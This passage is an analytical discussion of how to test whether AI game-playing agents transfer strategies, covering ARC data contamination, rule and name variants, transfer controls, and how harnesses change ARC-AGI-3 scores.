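Contamination means earlier exposure to the test material or close copies of it. The clearest sign is a model using information that the test didn't provide. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, found an example in the ARC-AGI puzzles, the predecessors of the interactive games in ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People usually see the grids in colour, while language models receive them as rows of digits from 0 to 9.

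Chollet and colleagues' prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet in its written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to them. Even a model that knew the ten colours but not their order would have a one in 90 chance of matching both digits by luck. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are well represented in the model's training.

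This doesn't mean the model had seen the answers. ARC has hundreds of public puzzles, but the official scores come from others that the organisers keep off the web. Chollet and colleagues argue that a model can still overfit to the benchmark if the public and hidden puzzles are similar enough, by learning what ARC puzzles tend to be like without memorising any hidden ones. They think this has happened with the first two versions, but say they can't tell whether it was deliberate or precisely measure how much it helps.

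Renaming could give a partial answer. A tester could reassign the ten digits within each puzzle, so that every 3 becomes a 7 and every 6 becomes a 1, and change the correct answer in the same way. This would not change the logic of puzzles where the digits are only labels, so a lower score would suggest that the model had relied on the familiar codes. Even if the score stayed the same, the model might still have benefited from knowing the general style of the puzzles, because they would still look like ARC puzzles.

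A model that names the right colours has probably seen ARC data, but one that shows no such sign may have seen just as much. Searching the training data for the test questions would be more direct, though it can miss paraphrases and requires access to the data.

### Reading the two changes together

Changing a game's rules and changing its names test different things, so a tester learns most by making each change separately and both together. Including the original, that gives four versions of the game.

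| | Names kept | Names changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules kept** | Original game: recall and reasoning can both help | Renamed game: advice is still correct but harder to recall |
| **Rules changed** | Rule variant: recalled advice may be wrong | Renamed variant: wrong advice is also harder to recall |

The next table gives the most likely explanation for each of several patterns of results. These explanations depend on all four versions being about equally hard, as shown by testing people or a model trained on each version.

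| Original | Renamed | Rule variant | Renamed variant | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | high | The model works from the stated rules, at least over changes of this size |
| high | low | low | low | The model relies on recall, or has trouble with any unfamiliar wording |
| high | high | low | high | The model can use the new rule, but familiar names draw it back to the old one |
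| high | high | low | low | The strategy doesn't depend on names but works only under the old rules |
| high | low | high | low | The model needs the familiar words, or the rule change was too small to make recalled advice wrong |

The third pattern is easy to miss without the fourth version of the game. Take invented scores of 80 for the original, 70 for the renamed game, 30 for the rule variant and 60 for the renamed variant. The rule change costs 50 points under the familiar names but only 10 under new ones:

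(80 − 30) − (70 − 60) = 40

About 40 points of the loss therefore come from the clash between the new rule and the old names, and only 10 from the new rule itself. A tester who ran only the rule variant might have concluded that the model could hardly adapt to new rules. The subtraction is meaningful only if the model scores well above zero on the renamed game before the rule changes. Otherwise the rule change can't lower the score much, and the loss attributed to the clash will look large whatever the cause.

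A low score in any cell can still come from a misread instruction, so the validity check from GeneralPoints is useful in all four. The tester can also ask the model what a king is worth before it plays. A wrong answer shows that the model misunderstood the instruction, but a right one is weaker evidence, since the model may state the new value and then calculate with the old one.

Tests in the GeneralPoints dispute have so far covered only part of this grid. The card test changed the king's value but kept its name, and the Sokoban test changed the names of the moves but kept the rules. None replaced the K with an unfamiliar symbol worth 13. If a model fine-tuned on a single set of card values solved hands with the new symbol but failed the same hands with K worth 13, the cause would be the learned link between K and 10 rather than an inability to use a value given in the prompt.

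## Testing on whole games the agent has not met

Changing a king's value or renaming a card leaves most of the game unchanged. If a team claims that its agent has a general strategy for board games, the natural test is a board game the agent has never played. The result is harder to interpret than that of a rule variant because so much changes at once. The agent may fail because it can't make sense of the new screen, or succeed because the new game uses the same buttons as the old one.

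### Games that nobody could prepare for

When most game programs relied on hand-written strategy, Pell (1992) argued in *METAGAME* that a program's wins at chess were weak evidence about the program, because its programmers had done most of the analysis. He imagines a researcher who will soon receive the rules of an unknown game, must write a program to play it against strong opponents, and earns money for each win. A list of champion programs would be useless to the researcher if the game wasn't on it. Searching many moves ahead requires a formula for judging positions, which the researcher would have to work out for each game. The generality of the advice that experts can offer shows how general their methods are.

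Pell proposed holding the contest on games generated after the entries are submitted. Entrants know the class of games in advance, such as "symmetric chess-like games", and have a copy of the program that generates them. The entries then receive the rules of each new game but no further human help. Pell suggested 24 hours for analysing a new game, 20 minutes for playing it and 3 minutes for reflection between games, though he called these limits arbitrary.

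He also considered asking people to invent the games. Their games might be more interesting, but entrants would have to guess at the designers' tastes, whereas everyone can see from a public generator what the class contains. The class has to be varied enough that nobody can analyse every game beforehand and build the results into a program, but narrow enough that the games share some structure.

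In 2005, researchers at Stanford University set up a similar competition called General Game Playing. Świechowski and Mańdziuk, in *Specialized vs. Multi-Game Approaches to AI in Games*, explain that agents receive the rules in a logical language with no built-in notion of a board, a piece or even addition, so each game's rules must define these. Agents usually have between a few seconds and a few minutes to prepare, and they must do everything without human help.

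The first winner, in 2005, tried to derive strategic features from the rules, such as how many more legal moves it had than its opponent. From 2007 until Świechowski and Mańdziuk wrote, every winner used Monte Carlo tree search. This method simulates many games from the current position, often with random moves, and gradually concentrates on the moves that turn out well. At each position s in its tree of possible futures, it picks the move a with the highest value of

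Q(s, a) + C·√(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the move's average result so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried that move there. The constant C controls how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

The formula doesn't refer to any particular game, so it is about as general as a rule can be across this class. But, like DreamerV3, tree search is general only as an algorithm. It builds its statistics from scratch for each game, so a win in the competition isn't evidence that anything an agent learned in one game helped it in another.

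### Measuring what carries over

To test a learned agent, a team first divides its games into training games and test games. If it has only a few, it can leave out one at a time. With seven games, it would train seven agents on six games each and test each agent on the game left out. The team then either freezes the agent or gives it a fixed amount of practice in the test game, such as 100 episodes. Control agents without the earlier training take the same test under the same conditions. Finally, the team repeats the experiment with new random seeds and other games, because one training run may be lucky and one pair of games may be unusually alike.

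The head start, called the jumpstart in the research literature, is the agent's zero-shot score in the test game minus the initial score of an agent without the earlier training. Learning speed is how quickly the agent improves with practice, which testers often measure as the time it needs to reach a chosen score. Negative transfer means that the earlier training makes the agent learn the new game more slowly or play it worse.

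These measures can disagree. The table gives invented scores for two agents as they practise a new game.

| Hours of practice | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 10 | 20 | 35 | 55 | 70 |
| Earlier training on another game | 25 | 40 | 55 | 62 | 64 |

The agent with earlier training starts 15 points ahead and reaches a score of 55 in two hours instead of four. But after eight hours it is 6 points behind, perhaps because habits from the old game interfere. A team would therefore report successful transfer if it stopped after one hour, but negative transfer if it looked only at the final score. If the earlier training took ten hours, the agent needed 12 hours in total to reach 55. That total matters to someone who wants a good player with little training, but not to someone who only wants to know whether anything carried over.

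McEwan and Thielscher, in *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing*, describe experiments with mixed results. In one, the Actor-Mimic network learned from expert networks on 13 games and then trained on seven new ones, and the earlier training helped in six of the seven. In another, a network that had mastered the game PuckWorld learned Snake much faster than usual, but training on Snake first didn't speed up PuckWorld, so testing only one direction would not have shown what happens in the other.

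Their own work used Generalised AlphaZero, which combines tree search with a neural network and can learn any game written in the competition's rule language. In three of four games it learned to beat ordinary tree search, but this took one to seven hours, and the competition typically allows ten minutes. Starting from a trained network could greatly reduce training time for variants of a familiar game. The most successful starting network had learned from several experts, each trained on a different game.

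### Why the untrained model is not enough of a control

With language models, the obvious control is the same model before its training on games. But training on almost any text-based game may teach a model to give answers in the required format, avoid illegal moves and reason for longer before answering. Each of these could raise its score in a new game without improving its strategy.

Suppose an untrained model wins 20% of its matches in a new game, and 35% after training on game A. Another copy wins 32% after an equal amount of training on an unrelated task with the same answer format, such as sorting lists of words.

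- Total gain after training on A: 35 − 20 = 15 points
- Gain from the unrelated task: 32 − 20 = 12 points
- Gain from A beyond the unrelated task: 35 − 32 = 3 points

So at most 3 of the 15 points are specific to A's strategy, and even those might come from something else, such as a similar way of describing the board. This limit assumes that the unrelated task taught no useful strategy. If it did, we would underestimate what the model learned from A by comparing it with this control.

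A difference of 3 points is also hard to measure. With 200 matches per model, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points. Reducing it to 1.5 points takes about 2,000 matches per model, and that accounts only for luck during the matches. Results also vary between training runs, so the team should train several copies of each model.

### Three tests of language models

*Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to reason about its opponent. Before each move, the model writes down its guesses about what the opponent intended, what move the opponent expects from it, and what the opponent will do next. Training rewards the model for winning and for guessing correctly. A second copy of the model judges the guesses by comparing them with the opponent's actual reasoning and moves.

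He et al. trained agents on three small games and tested each on a larger relative of its training game. Where the table lists two scores, they are for moving first and moving second. MARSHAL is another model of the same size that learned by playing games against itself.

| Training game for Strat-Reasoner | Test game | Untrained Qwen3-4B | MARSHAL | Strat-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | Connect Four, weaker opponent | 63.2 / 57.0 | 67.0 / 69.9 | 70.4 / 70.3 |
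| Tic-Tac-Toe | Connect Four, stronger opponent | 62.8 / 58.4 | 70.7 / 67.0 | 75.9 / 69.3 |
| Kuhn poker | Leduc Hold'em | 61.4 / 56.2 | 66.4 / 69.2 | 70.1 / 66.6 |
| MiniHanabi | SimpleHanabi | 55.5 | 65.7 | 68.6 |

Across the seven scores, Strat-Reasoner averaged about 11 points more than the untrained model but only about 2 points more than MARSHAL. Most of its gain may therefore come from game training of any kind, and reasoning about the opponent may have added little. No control was trained on an unrelated task, so some of the gain might not depend on games. The 2-point gap may also be noise, since Strat-Reasoner, when moving first in Connect Four, scored over 5 points more against the stronger opponent than against the weaker one, the opposite of what one would expect.

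He and colleagues conclude that the method improves strategic reasoning across diverse games, but their choice of games supports a narrower claim. Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four both involve completing a line while blocking the opponent's. The two poker games are similarly close, as are the two versions of Hanabi. A rule such as "block a line that is one short" would help in both line games but not in card games. Testing the Tic-Tac-Toe agent on Leduc Hold'em would have been a better test of general strategic reasoning.

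The developers of STRATAGEM tried to favour general rules during training. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, point out that a win gives the same reward to "King beats Queen" as to listing the possible cases and calculating the expected value of each. They had GPT-4 rate the reasoning from each match and changed the training signal to

A_mod = A_game·φ + β·ψ

where A_game is how much better the result was than expected. The factor φ is near 1 if the reasoning uses abstract concepts and near 0 if it relies on the game's own terms, so a win with game-specific reasoning has little effect on training. The last term gives a small bonus for reasoning that develops over the match, with β set to 0.2.

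The baseline for STRATAGEM was SPIRAL, an earlier method that learns only from results. Both methods trained the same base model on the same three games with the same settings. In three unseen games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, STRATAGEM's win rate was 35% in Snake (15% for SPIRAL), 96% in Pig Dice (76%) and 80% in Truth and Deception (72%).

This is a well-matched comparison of the two training signals, but Feng and colleagues report only ten matches per game for each rate. With ten matches, the 20-point lead in Snake is about one standard error. (A rate of 96% isn't possible in ten matches, even counting draws as half, so there may have been several sets of ten.) They also don't report how the untrained model did in these games, so we can't tell how much either method improved it.

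Their results outside games are more revealing. They trained separate models on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game, then tested each on writing short programs. The three models solved 78.5%, 77.3% and 78.2% of the problems, while the untrained model solved about 68%. Most of the gain probably came from something common to all three training runs, such as learning to reason in an orderly way or to complete an answer properly, because a board game, a card game and a bargaining game are unlikely to teach strategies that are equally useful for programming. Training a control model for the same amount on an unrelated task could show whether the gain required games.

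Reasoning can also sound abstract without reflecting a rule that works widely. Two other language models broadly agreed with GPT-4's ratings, and human annotators rated STRATAGEM's reasoning as more abstract than SPIRAL's, but they were all judging text. A model could learn to write about expected value while choosing its moves by a narrower rule, and φ would reward it for the writing.

### When the agent writes new rules in the new game

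In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) tested an agent that starts a game without being given the rules. After every five episodes, a language model reviews what happened and updates a rulebook, much as in *Memento 3*, and a playbook of strategic advice. During training, reinforcement learning also adjusts the model's weights.

One agent trained on Minesweeper and another on Frozen Lake, in which the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes. Each agent then moved to the other game with its model's weights frozen, but continued to update its rulebook and playbook. In Minesweeper, the agent from Frozen Lake reached a success rate of 46.9%, compared with 53.5% for the agent trained on Minesweeper and 25.8% for an untrained model given the correct rules.

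The agent's weights stayed fixed, but it practised in the new game and wrote down what it learned. The test therefore allowed it to adapt, although the results table lists this as zero-shot transfer. Being good at working out rules from experience would help in both games, even though "avoid the holes" is no help in Minesweeper. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent transfers its ability to learn, reason and plan, and does not need to carry over the rules of a particular game.

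It isn't clear how much of this ability came from training on Frozen Lake, because the untrained model, unlike the transferred agent, also had no opportunity to write its own rulebook and playbook. The experiment lacked a control in which an untrained model starts Minesweeper with an empty rulebook and updates it every five episodes. If that model stayed at 26%, the training would account for most of the gain, but if it also reached 45%, Frozen Lake would have contributed almost nothing. The model's pretraining data probably also included text about Minesweeper, so an invented game would be a better test of whether it can discover rules.

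A tester could also give the untrained model the rulebook and playbook that the trained agent wrote for Minesweeper. This would show whether the trained agent writes better advice or is better at using it.

### A search for general game-playing algorithms

Code makes it easier to keep general and game-specific rules apart. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite tree-search programs, tested the results on 50 games, and built on the most successful versions. They divided each program into a search mechanism, which had to be the same for every game, and a heuristic for judging moves and positions in one game. With this division, an excellent heuristic was less likely to make a poor search mechanism look good.

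They then tested the search mechanisms on 19 games that had not been used in the process, including Hanabi, Amazons and the card game Skat. A language model wrote new heuristics for these games from their rules. In each game, the discovered mechanism and 15 established ones used the same heuristic and had 50 milliseconds per move, so differences in their results had to come from the search.

Over five independent runs, the discovered mechanisms ranked above PUCT, a standard search method, in an average of 65% of the training games and 62% of the held-out games. They also ranked above PUCT in 70% of 360 computer-generated games, which reduces the worry that the language model had already read about the test games. The advantage nearly disappeared in 17 games where neural networks replaced the written heuristics, with the discovered mechanisms ranking higher in 53% of them (standard error 8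 percentage points).

One of the mechanisms includes a rule that is easy to state. It multiplies the amount of exploration by

1 + 0.05·ln(number of legal moves)

so it explores about 12% more than the baseline with 10 legal moves and 26% more with 200. This looks like a perfectly general rule, but when Li and colleagues removed the mechanism's components one at a time, none of them turned out to help in every group of games. The mechanism can be general as a whole even if some of its rules help only in certain kinds of game.

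The results also show that a general search method contains little strategic knowledge. The discovered mechanisms lost nearly every match against specialised programs for individual games when those programs were set to medium or high difficulty. Even at the lowest setting, they scored at most 7% in chess and 10% in Go on a small board, although they reached between 32% and 41% in Othello. Li and colleagues conclude that search can improve on the available knowledge for judging positions but can't make up for a lack of it.

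### Familiar pictures and familiar buttons

Different commercial video games often have much in common. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that follows written instructions such as "go to the spaceship" in 3D games. It sees the screen, uses a keyboard and mouse, and learned by imitating human players. To test transfer, the SIMA team trained separate agents, each with one environment left out, and tested each agent on the environment it had not trained on.

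The agents had never learned to act in the held-out environments, but SIMA's vision components, which turn images into a form the rest of the agent can use, had already trained on pictures from some of the test games. For those games, the test can't separate what the agent learned about acting from what its vision components had learned about the game's appearance. The exception is *Goat Simulator 3*, because the team hadn't used any of its images to tune the vision components.

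In *Goat Simulator 3*, the agent that had never trained on the game did about as well as a specialist trained only on that game. This is evidence of transfer, but the specialist was a fairly weak standard because the team had little data from the game to train it on. The team also trained only one copy of each comparison agent. Across the environments, agents with similar overall scores could have different abilities. Specialists were better at actions peculiar to their game, while agents new to a game were better at skills that many games require.

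Those common skills included walking down a hill and picking out an object by its colour. The agents could also take advantage of most games using the left mouse button to grab things. They did especially well in WorldLab, a research environment where many tasks required only such skills and the underlying software was the same as in some training environments.

The SIMA team checked for another possible confound. If a scene contains a knife, a carrot and a chopping board, an agent might cut the carrot without understanding the instruction to do so. The team therefore trained a control agent that received no instructions. It did very poorly, so doing the obvious thing in each scene wasn't enough to succeed.

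*SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the successor agent beat the original by more than 10% in each of two games absent from its training, ASKA and Minecraft. But the agent is built on Gemini, a language model whose training data very likely included a great deal about Minecraft. ASKA is far less famous, so success there is better evidence that the agent can cope with an unfamiliar game.

Luo and colleagues recommend separating three kinds of transfer. Perception transfers if the agent still recognises things when their appearance changes. Control transfers if it can still carry out its intentions with different buttons or timing. Rule reasoning transfers if it can work out what to do when the goals, legal moves or effects of actions change. A new game may change appearance, controls and rules at once, so testers also need versions that change only one of them.

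| Kind of transfer | Change | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | colours, shapes, camera angle | controls and rules |
| Control | button assignments, speed | appearance and rules |
| Rule reasoning | goals, legal moves, effects of actions | appearance and controls |

SIMA's successes in new games were mostly in perception and control. Luo and colleagues describe a similar pattern in agents they trained under 120 combinations of model size, amount of data and variety of games. The agents first learned to use the interface, which helped across many games. Later they learned about particular worlds, which helped only in the training games and others like them. So a high score on a test made up mainly of short tasks, such as "turn left" or "pick up the red block", is weak evidence that the agent can transfer a strategy.

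### When nothing seems to transfer

A poor score in a new game doesn't prove that the agent learned no general rule, because the rule may not apply to that game. For example, a rule about returning balls doesn't apply to chess.

The agent may also choose well but act too slowly. Luo and colleagues describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of 100 small games when they ran in real time and 75% of the same games when they paused while the model worked. From the 9% alone, someone might have concluded that the model couldn't work out what to do.

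Sometimes the test is too hard for any method to pass. In another experiment that Luo and colleagues describe, a small model learned from programs that played two or three browser games, then attempted two tasks in each of two new games. On the easier tasks it succeeded in 26 and 24 of 30 attempts, against at most 19 and 12 for the other methods. On the harder tasks every method scored zero, because reaching the target took more than the 100 steps allowed. Partial progress was more informative. In Doodle Jump the model got 39% of the way to the target, compared with 24% for the best alternative. In GeoDash it did no better than the alternative.

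A network can also contain useful knowledge that does not affect its first moves. In Generalised AlphaZero, the network's final layers turn the output of the earlier layers into a probability for each move. If a new game has completely different moves, McEwan and Thielscher reset these final layers to random values and keep the earlier ones. The agent at first chooses moves more or less at random, so its zero-shot score may be no better than an untrained agent's. If it then learns faster than an untrained agent with the same structure, the earlier layers must have contained something useful that the zero-shot score did not show.

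## Separating the agent's rules from those its developers supplied

A strategy can also exist outside the network. Suppose a developer tells a language model to keep its paddle level with the ball, and the model then wins at Pong. The model followed a sound rule, but the developer found it. The score would be the same if the model had worked out the rule alone.

Developers turn a language model into an agent by building a harness around it. A harness consists of the prompts, the tools the model can call, the memory that carries over between steps, and the code that decides when to call the model and what to do with its reply. Each of these can contain part of a strategy. Many harnesses also let the agent save notes or programs, so it may begin a run with a strategy it wrote in an earlier one.

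Whether a rule is general is a separate question from whether the agent found it. "Change one thing at a time when you experiment" helps in almost any unfamiliar game, even if it comes from a developer's prompt. A note the agent wrote after its own experiments may apply to only one level.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores unfamiliar games

Much of the recent argument about harnesses concerns ARC-AGI-3. Each of its games shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

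Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning the ARC Prize Foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. The foundation uses the last 55, which are fully private, for a prize competition. It gave the private games mechanics that overlap little with those of the public ones, so that studying the public games would be poor preparation.

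The score depends on how many actions the agent needs when it meets a game for the first time. If h is the number of actions a typical successful human player took on a level, and a is the agent's number, the agent's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a cap of 115%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, an agent that completes only the first three can score at most (1 + 2 + 3) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6), or 29%.

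Because the ratio is squared, blind trial and error earns almost no credit, even if it eventually succeeds. Only moves in the game count as actions, while reasoning, tool calls and programs that the agent runs for itself do not. The score can therefore distinguish an agent that understands a game from one that relies on trial and error, but a plan earns the same credit whether the model or the harness supplied it.

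### Overfitting to a game and overfitting to the benchmark

The ARC Prize Foundation tries to keep two kinds of overfitting out of its official results. Task-specific overfitting means testing an agent on games that it or its developers already knew. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human play. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on large numbers of imitations or by putting strategies for such games into its harness.

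An agent of the second kind may have rules that are general across all 135 games. Those rules still count as overfitted, because the whole benchmark is one domain under the foundation's main claim.

The foundation supports its policy with an experiment. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the full set of 25, which the researchers had not yet had access to. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of them. On BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. From the gain on TR87, the foundation concludes that the model could read the screen and use the controls. It also concludes that a harness's performance on games its builders have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones.

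The example fits the first conclusion much better than the second. TR87 was not among the three games, so the 97.1% is a success on a game that the builders hadn't worked with. BP35 may also be harder. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 6 of 12 people finished TR87 but only 2 of 14 finished BP35. The two results still show that a harness can greatly improve performance on one unseen game and not improve it at all on another, so a tester needs many games to judge a harness.

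A commenter in the online discussion *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* objected that there is no need to exclude overfitted harnesses, because they should already do badly on the hidden games. That is a good argument about task-specific overfitting, but the foundation's reasoning, which the commenter had read and rejected, is mainly about domain-specific overfitting. A harness full of strategies for ARC-AGI-3 could also do well on the hidden games, which have the same format and make similar demands, and still be useless in any other domain. A tester has to try the harness outside the benchmark to detect this.

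Hidden games may still expose many developer-supplied rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the competition's first winners. The leading team found that its model played worse with hand-crafted tools than when left to improvise. The third-placed entry could generate several candidate actions and choose among them, but its best run had this switched off. Its author also found that results on the public games poorly predicted those on the hidden leaderboard. These are a few entrants' experiences with fairly small models, not controlled comparisons, but they support the commenter's view.

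ARC Prize monitors the gap between public and hidden scores for signs of overfitting, which requires knowing what gap to expect from an agent that has seen neither set. The foundation's original paper describes the public games as materially easier, but its current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Leaked semi-private games would therefore widen the gap if the policy is right, but narrow it if the paper is.

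A tester can also read the harness's prompts and control code, which are readable, unlike a network's weights, and ask line by line in which other environments each instruction would help. The discussion had started with a harness from the company Symbolica that scored 36% on the public games. Another commenter, lairv, in *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, passed on its makers' statement that it wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet answered that it was entirely specific, as anyone could see from the prompts.

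### One model, several scores

At launch in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation gave models almost no harness. A short prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its reply would carry over to the next turn. The best of four frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

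OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two figures aren't comparable because the official leaderboard doesn't use the public games.

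The Decoder also reports Chollet's response, which was to judge a harness by its origin. He rules out harnesses that were made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that the provider offers to all its customers and didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3. This criterion is practical because a tester can usually find out what a setting was made for, even when it is hard to tell how much it helps.

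ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations.

The table shows the best official scores of four models.

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the provider |
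|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the standard set-up understates how well it can work out unfamiliar games, since it mastered nearly all of them when it kept its own reasoning. Losing that reasoning and the summaries of earlier play lowered its score by 37 points.

GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings support the same conclusion. On the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning effort and 17.5% at the lowest, but 35.2% with reasoning off. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to put its conclusions in its visible notes, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings.

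The adapter doesn't contain rules for any game. ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra recorded objects, controls and plans in its own compact notation as it played. The rules for each game were therefore the model's own, in the sense that no developer wrote them into the harness. The scores can't rule out the other form of domain-specific overfitting, in which a provider trains a model on imitations of the games beforehand.

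### When the harness supplies only a procedure

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested the same agent outside ARC-AGI-3. The agent uses OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, which can write programs, run them and save files. Rodionov kept the agent's prompts, code and tools the same across the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, the text-based labyrinths of AGI Maze, and the practical command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench.

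Rodionov then changed one instruction. Instead of telling Codex to keep working until it had finished, it now told Codex to stop and report whenever it was unsure how to proceed. Nobody read the reports. A simple program replied by reminding Codex of the goal, suggesting that it reread the environment description if necessary, and telling it to continue.

The change raised average scores on ARC-AGI-3 by between 1.4 and 7.3 points in all four combinations of model and reasoning effort. It also raised them in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, although Rodionov had developed it on ARC-AGI-3 and hadn't used maze results to choose it. On Terminal-Bench the effects were small and went both ways. "Stop when unsure" thus seems to apply to at least two families of games, but the developer supplied this rule.

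Even so, the general agent did worse on ARC-AGI-3 than an agent Rodionov specialised for it. The specialised agent's harness sorted observations by level and attempt, required Codex to keep a written account of how the game worked, and handled restarts. The harness contained no rules or solutions for particular games. The general agent had the information and tools to do all of this itself.

To see how much one such procedure matters, Rodionov gave the general agent a scripted reset. The description of ARC-AGI-3 already told the agent to reset the game after losing and to avoid resetting at other times. In the new version, Codex had to report that it had lost, and the control program pressed reset. The share of the gap that this closed is

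(score with scripted reset − score without it) / (specialised agent's score − score without it)

The table gives the results, along with the increase in cost, which Rodionov estimates from the amount of text the model read and wrote.

| Model and effort | General agent | With scripted reset | Specialised agent | Gap closed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 | 60% | 197% |
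| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 48% | 126% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 49% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 | 34% | 5% |

A few lines of code that added no information about any game closed between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Rodionov points out that the agent may have improved because it used its information better or because it did more computation, and that the experiments don't separate the two. More computation is a serious possibility for GPT-5.5, whose cost more than doubled. It is a less convincing explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort, which gained 7 points while its cost rose 11%. A higher cost can also result from success, because an agent that reaches more levels plays for longer.

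By the test of scope, the scripted reset is a domain-specific procedure. It depends on ARC-AGI-3's signal for a lost game and on what that environment's reset command does, so it has no use on Terminal-Bench. It contains no knowledge about any one game, and the agent already had the fact it relies on. The harness also made the decision to reset, which the agent would otherwise have had to remember to make correctly every time.

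The scripted reset may contain a more general rule. It forces Codex to stop after every lost attempt, and Codex then gets a reminder of the goal. The benefit may come from this pause and have little to do with who presses reset. A control could settle this by making Codex stop and report after each loss, then letting it reset the game itself. If that version did equally well, the useful rule would be "stop and reconsider after a failure", which a developer could supply in any environment with repeated attempts.

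Rodionov's results also show how much a harness can change a single model's score. The figures below are all for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on the 25 public games. The first two are from OpenAI and the rest are from Rodionov.

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| General agent, original instruction | 89.6% |
| General agent, told to stop when unsure | 91.0% |
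| General agent with scripted reset | 93.3% |
| Specialised agent | 97.9% |

The jump from 38.3% to 89.6% has several possible causes. Rodionov's agent could write and run code, saw each screen as a picture as well as text, and had a longer description of how the games work. It could take up to 1,500 actions on a level, whereas the foundation's official tests stop at five times the human median. The word "general" applies to the agent, and the description of ARC-AGI-3 counts as part of the environment, so someone could make any agent look general by moving its domain knowledge into the description. Rodionov's comparisons avoid this problem because every version of the agent received the same description.

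### Notes and programs that agents write

If an agent writes its own rulebook, its rules may still be narrow even though no developer supplied them. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) tested this in *Continual-ARC* with the older ARC grid puzzles.

An agent works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes back several times with a new grid, so a saved answer is useless but a saved rule is not. The agent pays one point for each example it asks for and one for each wrong answer, and a puzzle it fails to solve costs 16. At the end, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent and give it two tests, one with new grids for the same 25 rules and one with 100 unfamiliar rules. A control agent goes through everything with its notes wiped before each puzzle. The measure is

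share saved = (control's spending − agent's spending) / control's spending

so an agent that spends half as much as the control has saved 0.5. The table shows results for two fairly small language models, with 95% intervals for the unfamiliar rules.

| Model and what it kept | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, notes in an ordinary harness | −0.01 | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
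| Qwen3.5-9B, a library of checked programs | 0.65 | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, notes and programs with expert guidance | 0.74 | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.16) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, further training of its weights | 0.57 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35) |

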